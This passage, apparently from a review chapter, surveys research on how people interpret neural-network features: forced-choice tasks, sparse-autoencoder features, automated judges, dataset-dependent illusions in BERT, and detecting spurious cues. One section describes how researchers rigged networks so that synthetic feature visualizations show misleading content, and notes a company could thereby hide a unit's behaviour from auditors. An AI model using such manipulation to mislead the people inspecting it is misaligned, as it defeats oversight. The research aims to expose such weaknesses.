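Elimination also makes models harder to compare, because it helps more with some than with others. The 2023 study reported accuracy of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline from its score, the ranking reversed. ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 was 26 to 27.

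But subtracting the baseline is only one way to correct the scores. Suppose that viewers understand the unit in a proportion *k* of trials and always answer those correctly. In the remaining trials, they rely on elimination and are right at the baseline rate *b*. Their overall accuracy is then

$$accuracy = k + (1-k)\,b$$

Solving for *k* gives nearly equal values, 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. If we ignored elimination and set *b* to 50% for both, *k* would be 66% and 60%. The old task therefore overstates understanding under either correction, but the evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand than ResNet-50 is weak.

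### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that offer no wrong image to eliminate. Because a single unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, they also tested people on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) had already provided some evidence that this kind of approach helps. It reported forced-choice experiments with 481 people that used a related method to extract features and controlled for one of the task's confounds. People recognized the patterns behind the extracted features more reliably than those behind individual units, especially in deeper layers.

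In both of the new tasks, people study a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heat maps that mark where the feature is active in each photograph. In the location task, they then click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. A heat map of the new photograph, which they do not see, determines their score. Let *p* be the proportion of the photograph that the heat map marks less strongly than the clicked point, and let *p<sub>μ</sub>* be the same proportion for a point with the average value. The score is

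$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_{\mu}} & \text{if } p < p_{\mu} \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_{\mu}}{1 - p_{\mu}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *p<sub>μ</sub>* is 0.7, for example, clicking on a point where *p* is 0.85 earns 0.75.

A click on a point with the average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Random clicks would average less than that, 0.40 in this example and 0.30 if *p<sub>μ</sub>* were 0.9, as it might be for a feature that is active in one small spot. The study also had no group that clicked without seeing an explanation. In the occlusion experiment, people without reference images did better than chance, so some of the correct clicks here may come from good guesses about the main object.

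In the description task, people write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. There is no list of correct descriptions, so the researchers scored them indirectly. Plausibility measures how well a description matches small crops from the nine photographs, using CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Scoring with crops favors more specific descriptions. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same with whole photographs, but the second scored higher with crops.

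Neither measure shows whether a description fits the feature beyond its strongest examples. People could all agree on a plausible description that is too broad or too narrow. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a proxy, because there is no reliable way to check a description directly against a feature.

The final analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The six models were of a type called the vision transformer:

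| Model | Trained on | Location score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
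| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and adapt to particular tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled images, on location, plausibility and agreement. This may be partly because the test photographs came from ImageNet, which sorts images into named categories, and models trained on labels may organize such photographs in a way that people find easier to follow.

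The gap in location scores also depends on how the researchers measure where a feature is active. When they rescored the same clicks using a different kind of heat map, ViT-B remained first but fell to 73.8, and its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The smaller labelled-image model, ViT-S, dropped behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B's lead over the foundation models in plausibility was more robust, since it remained when the researchers replaced CLIP with six other models as the judge.

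The features themselves also depend on chance. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start, only about half of the original features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match. For the other models, the proportion ranged from 65% to 84%. Using only the matched features changed the location scores by at most 3.3 points, so unstable features do not explain the differences between models.

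Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that how well a model performs visual tasks is unrelated to how easily people understand its features. The correlations between ease of understanding and performance on image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with six models even a fairly strong relation can fail to reach significance.

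People did better with models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. Across the models, this property correlated at 0.91 with location scores and 0.99 with plausibility. The 2023 study, which used the forced-choice task, found no reliable link of this kind when it compared individual units within a model. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and features, so it is not clear which difference explains the different results.

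People also did better with models that agreed with human judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement on finer distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, made no clear difference. This is consistent with Sucholutsky and colleagues' finding that people learn more from a teacher whose sense of similarity is close to their own.

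### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on location and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Average confidence for all six models lay between 3.38 and 3.68, so DINOv2's lead was small. But if people could tell how well they understood a feature, DINOv2 should have ranked near the bottom on confidence. Colin and colleagues report correlations of only 0.34 between confidence and plausibility and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. Someone who chose a model by how understandable its features felt would have preferred DINOv2 to ViT-B, although ViT-B's location score was 15 points higher.

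Confidence predicted accuracy better in the 2023 forced-choice study. For almost all the models, people who saw photographs as references were right more often when they felt sure. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two models.

The tasks may explain the difference. In the forced-choice task, people feel sure when one new photograph looks clearly more like the strong activators than the other does. That resemblance usually leads them to the right answer, even if they have the wrong concept in mind. When they describe a feature, they have no second photograph to compare, and their confidence may depend on how alike the nine examples look. But similar examples can fit several descriptions. Confidence may therefore help show which forced-choice answers are reliable, but it is weak evidence that a written label is correct.

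### Automated judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit of GoogLeNet with human judges would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing human judges with simulated ones, and Issa, Liu and Klindt continue this work in *AutoPsych* (2026).

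Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in the forced-choice task with a program that compares images. For each new photograph *q*, the program calculates its average similarity, *s*, to the strong activators *E*<sup>+</sup> and to the weak ones *E*<sup>−</sup>. Its probability of picking the correct photograph *q*<sup>+</sup> over the wrong one *q*<sup>−</sup> is

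$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,s(q^{+},E^{+}) - s(q^{+},E^{-}) - s(q^{-},E^{+}) + s(q^{-},E^{-})\,\big]\Big)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability and α controls how decisive the program is. Like the exemplar model of categorization, the program compares a new case with every example in two categories. It never forms a concept that it could state in words.

Even so, the program's scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. Random variation in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. In a follow-up with 236 people, participants did worst on the units the program rated hardest and best on those it rated easiest. People may therefore succeed in the forced-choice task largely by judging overall resemblance.

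The program can also use elimination. If the strong activators are uninformative, both new photographs are about equally similar to them, and the two terms containing *E*<sup>+</sup> cancel. The terms containing *E*<sup>−</sup> remain, so the program still does better than chance whenever the wrong photograph looks more like the weak activators. The program's main use was to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, but some of the differences could come from how much elimination helps with each model.

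Other automated tests may also have shortcuts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies patterns in the structure of evaluation data that could inflate the scores of feature explanations, and describes ways to remove or separate them. Shortcuts would become a larger problem if developers trained networks to score well on such tests, which Zimmermann and colleagues hope will become possible. Training could then raise a network's score by making its weak activators easier to recognize, without helping people learn more about what its features respond to.

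## When the strongest examples suggest the wrong concept

Someone can study a feature's strongest examples carefully, without resorting to elimination, and still infer the wrong concept. Suppose the nine images that most strongly activate a feature all show cats. The obvious label is "cats", but any of these features could produce the same page:

| What activates the feature | Why the page shows only cats | What the label "cats" gets wrong |
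|---|---|---|
| Any furry animal | The dataset contains no other furry animals | Leaves out dogs and bears |
| Cats and car headlights, equally | Cats are far more common in the dataset | Leaves out headlights |
| Cats strongly, striped cloth weakly | Striped cloth never reaches the top | Leaves out striped cloth |
| Cats, except black ones | Inactive images cannot appear on the page | Includes black cats |

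The label is too broad for the feature that ignores black cats and too narrow for the others. A viewer who takes the ranking into account, as the Dalmatian example required, will know that the label may be too narrow, but cannot tell from the page what the label leaves out.

### One neuron, four datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was the first clear demonstration that the choice of dataset can mislead readers. BERT is an early language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each produced by one neuron in its final layer. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 included three about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and the band Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events and opened with a date. The top sentences from online novels described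 characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Each set looks coherent, but the three have nothing obvious in common.

To find out how common this was, the researchers gathered 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, two Wikipedia collections and the novels. They picked neurons at random and, for comparison, random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, so there is little reason to expect them to represent anything. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were strong activators or a random draw.

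| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators seldom agreed that random sentences had a pattern, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they found patterns in the strongest sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern, or anything else. Across the four datasets, a neuron's strongest sentences showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

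Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the datasets contain very different kinds of sentence, and a simple classifier could tell from BERT's representation of a sentence which dataset it came from. Second, BERT places similar sentences within each dataset close together, so the sentences furthest along in any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic. That topic need not be what the direction represents, just as the ten northernmost houses in a town may stand on the same street without "north" meaning that street. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

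A few unusual sentences also kept reappearing among the strongest examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of questions that differed most from the others filled 48% of top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10%, so these outliers were not its only cause.

The researchers advise checking an interpretation on several datasets, which could remove many false leads, as another of their analyses shows. They sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly each activated a neuron, then looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend within a single dataset, but only 1.9% did in all four datasets. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show a trend in one dataset and almost none would in all four, so some neurons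 do respond to something general.

This study covered ordinary neurons in one model. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is meant to respond to one thing, so these features may be less prone to the illusion. But examples from a dataset can't show how any feature responds to kinds of input missing from that dataset.

### Features with gaps

Readers can also be wrong about the kind of input that the examples show. If a feature responds to most harmful requests but not all, its examples will all be harmful requests, and readers won't be able to tell from them which requests it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often this happens. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

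For each feature, the language model GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 short passages that activated the feature, without any description of it, and asked to write ten more texts of the same kind. Ten of the passages were those that activated the feature most strongly. The other five were drawn at random, with stronger passages more likely to be chosen. The feature's sensitivity is the proportion of the new texts that activate it. If the examples all mention watermelons and the feature activates on seven of ten new sentences about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7.

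This method directly measures overgeneralization. The new texts are a sample from the concept a reader would infer from the examples, so the rate of overgeneralization is the proportion of these texts that fail to activate the feature, which is one minus the sensitivity. The method cannot detect undergeneralization because it never tests texts outside the inferred concept.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature autoencoder trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Most of those tested had high sensitivity. An automated test rated 1,347 as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (under 2%) on at most a fifth.

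GPT-4.1-mini might simply have written unsuitable texts, so annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate the feature and none of 16 texts written for a different feature. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, did not know which kind of text they were rating. The 83% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 24 texts, but the failed texts clearly belonged to the concept people saw in the examples.

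The proportion of features with large gaps may be different among those that are harder to test. The researchers left out 79% of the sample because those features activated too rarely or stopped activating when the surrounding text was shortened. Gaps were more common in larger autoencoders. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

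Feature absorption is one known cause of gaps. Training rewards an autoencoder for keeping few features active at once, so a "mathematics" feature may stay inactive when a more specific "algebra" feature is active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case from the larger model Gemma 2 9B. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. An expert noticed the gap when they saw the two features' examples side by side. The first feature's examples could not have shown the gap on their own, because they include only words that activate that feature.

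### Images built to activate a feature

Synthetic images can contain patterns that appear in no photograph, so they seem to avoid the limits of a dataset. But they usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, and the unit may respond to something quite different at such high activation.

*Don't trust your eyes* shows how far a unit's synthetic image can depart from the unit's ordinary behaviour when someone tampers with the network. The researchers wired a GoogLeNet unit that responds to feathers into a small circuit, part of which distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passes on the feather unit's response when the input is a photograph, and the response of a different unit, which detects donuts, when the input is synthetic. Anyone who created an image to activate the altered unit would see donuts, although the unit ignores donuts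 in photographs.

The researchers could make the synthetic images show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The researchers also used a trick that needs no detector. They added units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive for all the training photographs and respond only when activation rises above the level that photographs produce. The synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer were then nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

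A company could use such tricks to hide what a unit does from an auditor who relied on synthetic images. An auditor who used real photographs could detect the tricks, because the altered units respond to photographs as before. In a network nobody has tampered with, synthetic images are usually somewhat informative, as Borowski and colleagues' experiments showed. Even so, it is safer to check a label suggested by a synthetic image against ordinary inputs.

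### Testing better examples with people

A designer could show examples from the whole range of activation instead of only the strongest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether people can recognize a concept from weaker examples. Participants looked for an intruder, the one text in a group that did not activate the feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Across 56 features, participants found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the examples came from the highest activation levels. Weaker examples made the task harder, as less extreme photographs did in the forced-choice experiments, but accuracy remained above chance. Weaker examples may therefore work best alongside strong ones, which can suggest a concept for the reader to check against the weaker ones.

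Researchers also need to test labels on more than the strongest examples. In earlier studies, people usually rated how well a label matched a neuron's strongest images, and very different labels can pass that test. Imagine a set of 10,000 images and a neuron that is active on 30 of them, all showing dogs in collars. Ten of the 30 dogs are poodles, and these activate the neuron most strongly. All four of these labels fit the strongest images perfectly:

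| Label | Images it covers | Share of active images it covers | Share of covered images that are active | Correlation with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poodles in collars" | 10 | 33% | 100% | 0.58 |
| "Dogs in collars" | 30 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "Dogs" | 100 | 100% | 30% | 0.55 |
| "Animals" | 1,000 | 100% | 3% | 0.16 |

The correlation across all 10,000 images is lower for labels that are too narrow or too broad. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated this correlation for real neurons by asking online workers which images matched each label. Checking every image would have cost about $600 per label, so they instead showed workers the images most likely to affect the result and corrected for the uneven selection, which cut the cost to $0.72 per label.

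The workers judged labels from five automated methods for 200 neurons in two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Linear Explanations was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activation. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that some of the others produced overly specific labels because they used only the images that activated a neuron most strongly, although the methods differ in other ways. Even 0.19 is low, but the workers' mistakes reduced the scores. In a trial with known answers, they were wrong about 13% of the time.

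Inputs that resemble a feature's examples but do not activate it are a demanding test of how well people understand the feature. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read written explanations of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each one. They averaged 31.67 correct answers out of 50 with explanations from a method called Activation Oracles, compared with 25 expected from guessing, and did better with explanations from the paper's own method. The annotators read descriptions rather than examples, so the experiment does not show whether seeing similar but inactive texts would help people infer a concept from examples.

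Kim, Lee and colleagues showed three interpretability experts 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of its activation range, along with descriptions written by three language models. The experts judged whether the descriptions fitted and, if not, why. A classifier then extended each expert's judgments to features the expert had not inspected. The researchers compared the results with a reference set that one of them had compiled with help from a language model. The combined judgments of the experts and classifier identified between 67% and 87% of the features whose examples had no coherent pattern. A rule based only on automated scores identified 10% of these features and accepted 58% as well explained.

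The experts also accepted fewer of the well-explained features: between 55% and 75% in their combined judgments, compared with 84% for the automated rule. All three experts saw examples from the full range, so the study cannot show how much the weaker examples helped. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature activated, which would let people look for exceptions themselves. The researchers did not test this.

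### Testing better examples with language models

Experiments that use language models as readers can compare more kinds of evidence at lower cost. Their results may not apply to people, since models may generalize differently, as they did when they inferred "odd numbers" in the number game.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives models inputs that resemble a neuron's activating examples but barely activate it, and reports that this makes labels more precise. In a skin lesion classifier, for instance, the contrast revealed visual patterns linked to malignancy that activating examples alone had obscured.

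Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, compared several kinds of evidence on the same task. The reader, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to predict which of two similar images would activate a feature more. The researchers tested 1,000 features with five pairs of images each, in every combination of four image collections and two vision models. Averaging the eight results gives:

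| Evidence given to the language model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written description | 63.6% |
| Strong examples | 66.8% |
| Strong examples and interventions | 67.5% |
| Strong examples and low-activation examples | 71.7% |
| Strong examples, low-activation examples and interventions | 72.7% |

Low-activation examples raised accuracy the most, by about five percentage points, and helped in all eight comparisons. They are also easy to get, because any tool that ranks images by activation can already find them. The written descriptions did worst, although the same language model had written them from strong examples.

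To intervene, the researchers weaken or strengthen a feature inside the vision model, then use a decoder to turn the altered activity back into a picture. In one case, the high- and low-activation examples suggested that a feature responded to pale tail feathers, but it might have depended on the tail's pose or on whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to colour.

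Across all the features, adding interventions to both kinds of example raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, but by only one point on average. Adding them to strong examples alone lowered accuracy by more than three points in one ImageNet comparison. The interventions are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues checked single-feature interventions like these, the target feature changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

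Similar inputs remain difficult even for a description based on the full range of activation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) gave a language model up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The model wrote a one-sentence description, and a second model used it to predict which other texts would activate the feature. The score is the probability that the second model ranks a text that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

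For randomly chosen features from eight language models, average scores were between 0.70 and 0.83 when the texts that did not activate the feature were also chosen at random. They fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when those texts activated a similar feature. Some of the difficulty may come from having to describe a concept in one sentence. But the describing model had also seen only texts that activated the feature, and even a wide range of those cannot show which similar texts leave it inactive.

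## How people read sameness and variation within a set

Viewers can also learn about a model by comparing the examples in a set with one another, because the model is likely to use the features that the examples share and ignore those that vary. Suppose a railway-safety model classifies a photograph as dangerous, and the explanation shows five other photographs the model treats as similar. If all five show someone close to the tracks, but the people wear coats of many colours, then closeness to the tracks probably affects the decision and coat colour probably does not.

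This holds even when the model should not use the shared property. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) describes two faults that could make an irrelevant background appear in every example. An overfitted model uses the background in addition to the relevant features, while a model that has learned a shortcut uses the background instead. Either model may fail against a new background, as when a classifier that relies on grass does not recognize a cow on a beach. A repeated irrelevant background should therefore lower a viewer's opinion of the model.

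How much it should do so depends on how common the background is. Let *q* be the share of images in the dataset that have it, and let *π* be the viewer's initial probability that the model relies on it. If the model does, all five examples will have that background. If it does not, they will all have it by coincidence with probability *q*<sup>5</sup>, so

$$P(\text{model uses background} \mid \text{five matches}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,q^{5}}$$

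For a viewer who starts at 10%, this gives:

| Share of images with the background | Chance of five matches by coincidence | Probability that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0003 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 0.03 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.59 | 16% |

This is the size principle applied to one property of the images. Viewers who don't know the dataset cannot tell which row they are in.

Variation is also weaker evidence than it may seem. One example with a different background shows that the model does not require that background, but the model may still use it as a clue. Suppose that half the images in the dataset have the background, and that a model which uses it as a clue retrieves matching images 80% of the time. A viewer who initially sees a 10% chance that the model uses this clue should raise that to 23% after seeing four matches and one exception. A viewer who treats the exception as a refutation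 will instead conclude that the model does not use the background.

### Ratings of precise and varied sets

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested how people respond to sameness and variation. Thirty-three participants evaluated a simulated AI that classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. For each of 60 photographs, they first judged whether the decision was correct. They then saw five snippets from other images, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen in the photograph. They rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100, gave the set a short label and explained their rating.

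Müller built five kinds of set by hand. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, they looked like this:

| Kind of set | What the five snippets showed | Mean rating across all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalized over the action | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
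| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on, beside or away from the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People with similar clothing and no tracks | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalized sets lower than the precise ones, and no differently from sets that consistently showed the wrong action. They were much more critical when the relation to the tracks varied. Müller had expected people to rate the generalized sets as highly as the precise ones, because the generalized sets suggest that the AI has learned "being on the tracks", whatever the person is doing there.

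The labels are better evidence of what people inferred. Overall, 77% mentioned a relation to the tracks, 39% an action, and 9% a surface feature such as clothing. Labels mentioned an action about as often when all five people were doing the same thing (35%, in the wrong-action sets) as when their actions varied (37%, in the generalized sets). If people were naming what the snippets had in common, they should have mentioned the action more often when it was constant. In the wrong-relation sets, where the people shared an action but not a position, 87% of labels mentioned the relation to the tracks and only 37% the action.

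Participants therefore seem to have described what they considered important for danger, whether or not the snippets shared it. Some may have noted that the positions varied, since Müller counted any mention of a relation. Participants could also write only a word or short phrase per label, so they may have left out actions they had noticed. Actions did appear more often in labels for the precise sets (56%), where they were constant and also matched the original photograph.

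When participants explained their ratings, they often complained that the snippets differed too much from one another or from the photograph, but nobody complained that a set was too precise. Some lowered their rating because the photograph showed a man and the snippets included women, children or workers. Müller suggests that participants may have thought the AI's task was to find images that were as similar as possible, so any variation would look like a mistake. They may also have overlooked the actions, or felt that the precise sets already generalized enough because they varied in people's identity, clothing and surroundings.

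Participants may also have had a good reason to dislike variation in the action. Müller notes that train drivers use people's actions and body language to judge danger, so an AI that ignored actions could miss something useful. A better test would use a feature that clearly should not matter.

### A background that should not matter

Müller and Klausing used the scene background for this purpose. All their photographs came from a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only superficially. Fifty-nine participants rated a simulated AI in 128 trials, each with five complete images as the explanation. The researchers independently varied the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the person's action and the background. Each feature matched the classified photograph in either all five images or only two or three.

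| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants preferred consistency in all three relevant features. There was no statistically significant difference between their ratings for consistent and varied backgrounds, but if they had read the sets correctly, they would have given higher ratings when the background varied.

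Most participants (67.8%) gave repeated and varied backgrounds ratings that differed by less than five points, so the near-zero average difference was not mainly the result of opposite preferences canceling out. Another 23.7% preferred repetition by at least five points, and only 8.5% preferred variation by that much. Few preferred variation even though an instruction video had warned them, with an example, that explanations could be too similar to the classified image, raising doubts about whether the AI would recognize other images.

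When the distance to the tracks varied, participants gave higher ratings to sets with a repeated background. They also did so when distance and direction both varied but the action stayed the same. Such a set suggests that the AI takes a shortcut, relying on the scenery and ignoring where the person is. The interaction of all four features was only just significant (p = 0.039), so the exact combinations that produce this preference are uncertain.

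Müller and Klausing offer several possible reasons. Participants may have wanted the AI to get at least something right. They may also have read the images as they would read an explanation from another person, who might keep irrelevant details constant to make an important difference stand out. Or they may have replaced a hard question, whether the AI uses the right features, with an easier one, whether the features they could see matter for danger. Someone answering the easier question would ignore the background.

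*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that gives some evidence for this last account. Participants knew that the AI could only detect people, not judge danger, yet they rated it lower when the people it missed were in danger. The labels in the 2025 study of snippets also fit this account, since people wrote about the tracks even when the snippets had no relation to the tracks in common.

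Both studies of example sets used simulated AIs, hand-made explanations and people from a university participant pool. Experts might respond differently, because AI specialists know more about the shortcuts AIs can learn and train drivers know more about danger. Worrying similarities could also be harder to notice in real explanations, where the examples might all show rural scenes or sunny days rather than exactly the same background.

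The ratings are also a poor guide to what people inferred, because they depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. In the 2025 study, precise sets for a "dangerous" decision averaged 91 when participants agreed with the decision and 41 when they disagreed. That gap is larger than the difference between the best and worst kinds of set. Neither study used counterfactual simulation, such as showing the same trespasser against a new background and asking participants whether the decision would change.

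### Looking for a hidden flaw

Other researchers have built a flaw into a working classifier and tested whether people could detect it. In a well-known early experiment, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies in which only the wolves stood in snow. The classifier then called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there was not.

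Twenty-seven people first saw ten predictions, without explanations, from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Snow was therefore the one property that always went with the answer "wolf", but only 12 people mentioned it as a possible feature. After seeing which parts of the pictures had influenced the predictions, 25 mentioned it. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. The same people answered both times, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the predictions again.

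A cue is harder to find when the model uses it only sometimes. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained a network to tell apart two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, by the position of their legs. When the legs were ambiguous, colour gave an extra clue. Changing only the colour reversed 7% of the network's predictions, compared with 42% for the legs. The background had no consistent effect.

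The main study had 240 participants, 192 of whom were included in the analysis. They decided whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50% correct. One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". A second group saw counterfactual series, in which a program gradually altered an image to change the output. A third group saw sets of images that activated the same automatically discovered concept, with the relevant regions highlighted.

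| Explanation | All five attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual series | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concept sets | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Many people who missed the colour bias expected every image to fit the rule. One participant reasoned that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. People who thought in terms of tendencies, such as Peekies being more likely to be blue, coped better with the exceptions.

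The counterfactual series made colour easier to find because they showed it changing along with the output. Viewers of such a series have to reverse the usual rule and infer that the model uses the features that change and ignores those that stay the same. But the program also changed the background very slightly, and 12 participants concluded from this that the background was relevant.

The concept sets led people to worse answers than guessing. The concepts were only weakly related to the network's output, and the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so it could not separate colour from shape. These sets resemble the ones in Müller's studies, but here the researchers knew what the network used and could show that people drew the wrong conclusions.

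### Knowing what to look for

People looking for a flaw usually don't know what it is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained some dog-breed classifiers to rely on an artificial cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Two hundred people rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about the possible cues.

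One group saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Another saw heat maps of the important pixels. A third saw the results of a concept test, which measures how strongly a class depends on a property that someone has specified. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
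| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who did not know about the cues never clearly rejected a flawed model, and those who did know rejected it only when they had the concept test. People who saw influential training images gave the same median rating in every condition. Participants who did not know about the cues were more cautious than people who had no explanation, but by the same amount for flawed and sound models.

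To discover from influential training images that a model relies on a hospital tag, a person would have to explain a prediction for an image that has the tag, then notice that the retrieved images have it too. Someone who picked an image without the tag might see nothing suspicious. Even retrieved images with the tag could look reassuring. Adebayo and colleagues found that a common quality measure for these explanations, the share of retrieved images from the same class as the input, improved when the model relied on a spurious cue. Under this measure, consistency is a good sign, as it was for the participants who preferred repeated backgrounds.

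Recommendations may also underestimate how many people noticed the cue. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about individual attributes instead.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) provides a more favourable case. Six computer science graduate students marked undesirable concepts in models that make predictions from learned concepts. The instructions explained shortcuts, using wolves in snow as an example. For one type of model, students saw the ten image patches that most strongly activated each concept and marked concepts that did not focus on the right object. Pairs of students who judged the same model agreed 97.9% of the time when the model distinguished water birds from land birds, and 82.4% of the time when it distinguished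 cats from dogs. For another type of model, which described its concepts in words, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%, respectively.

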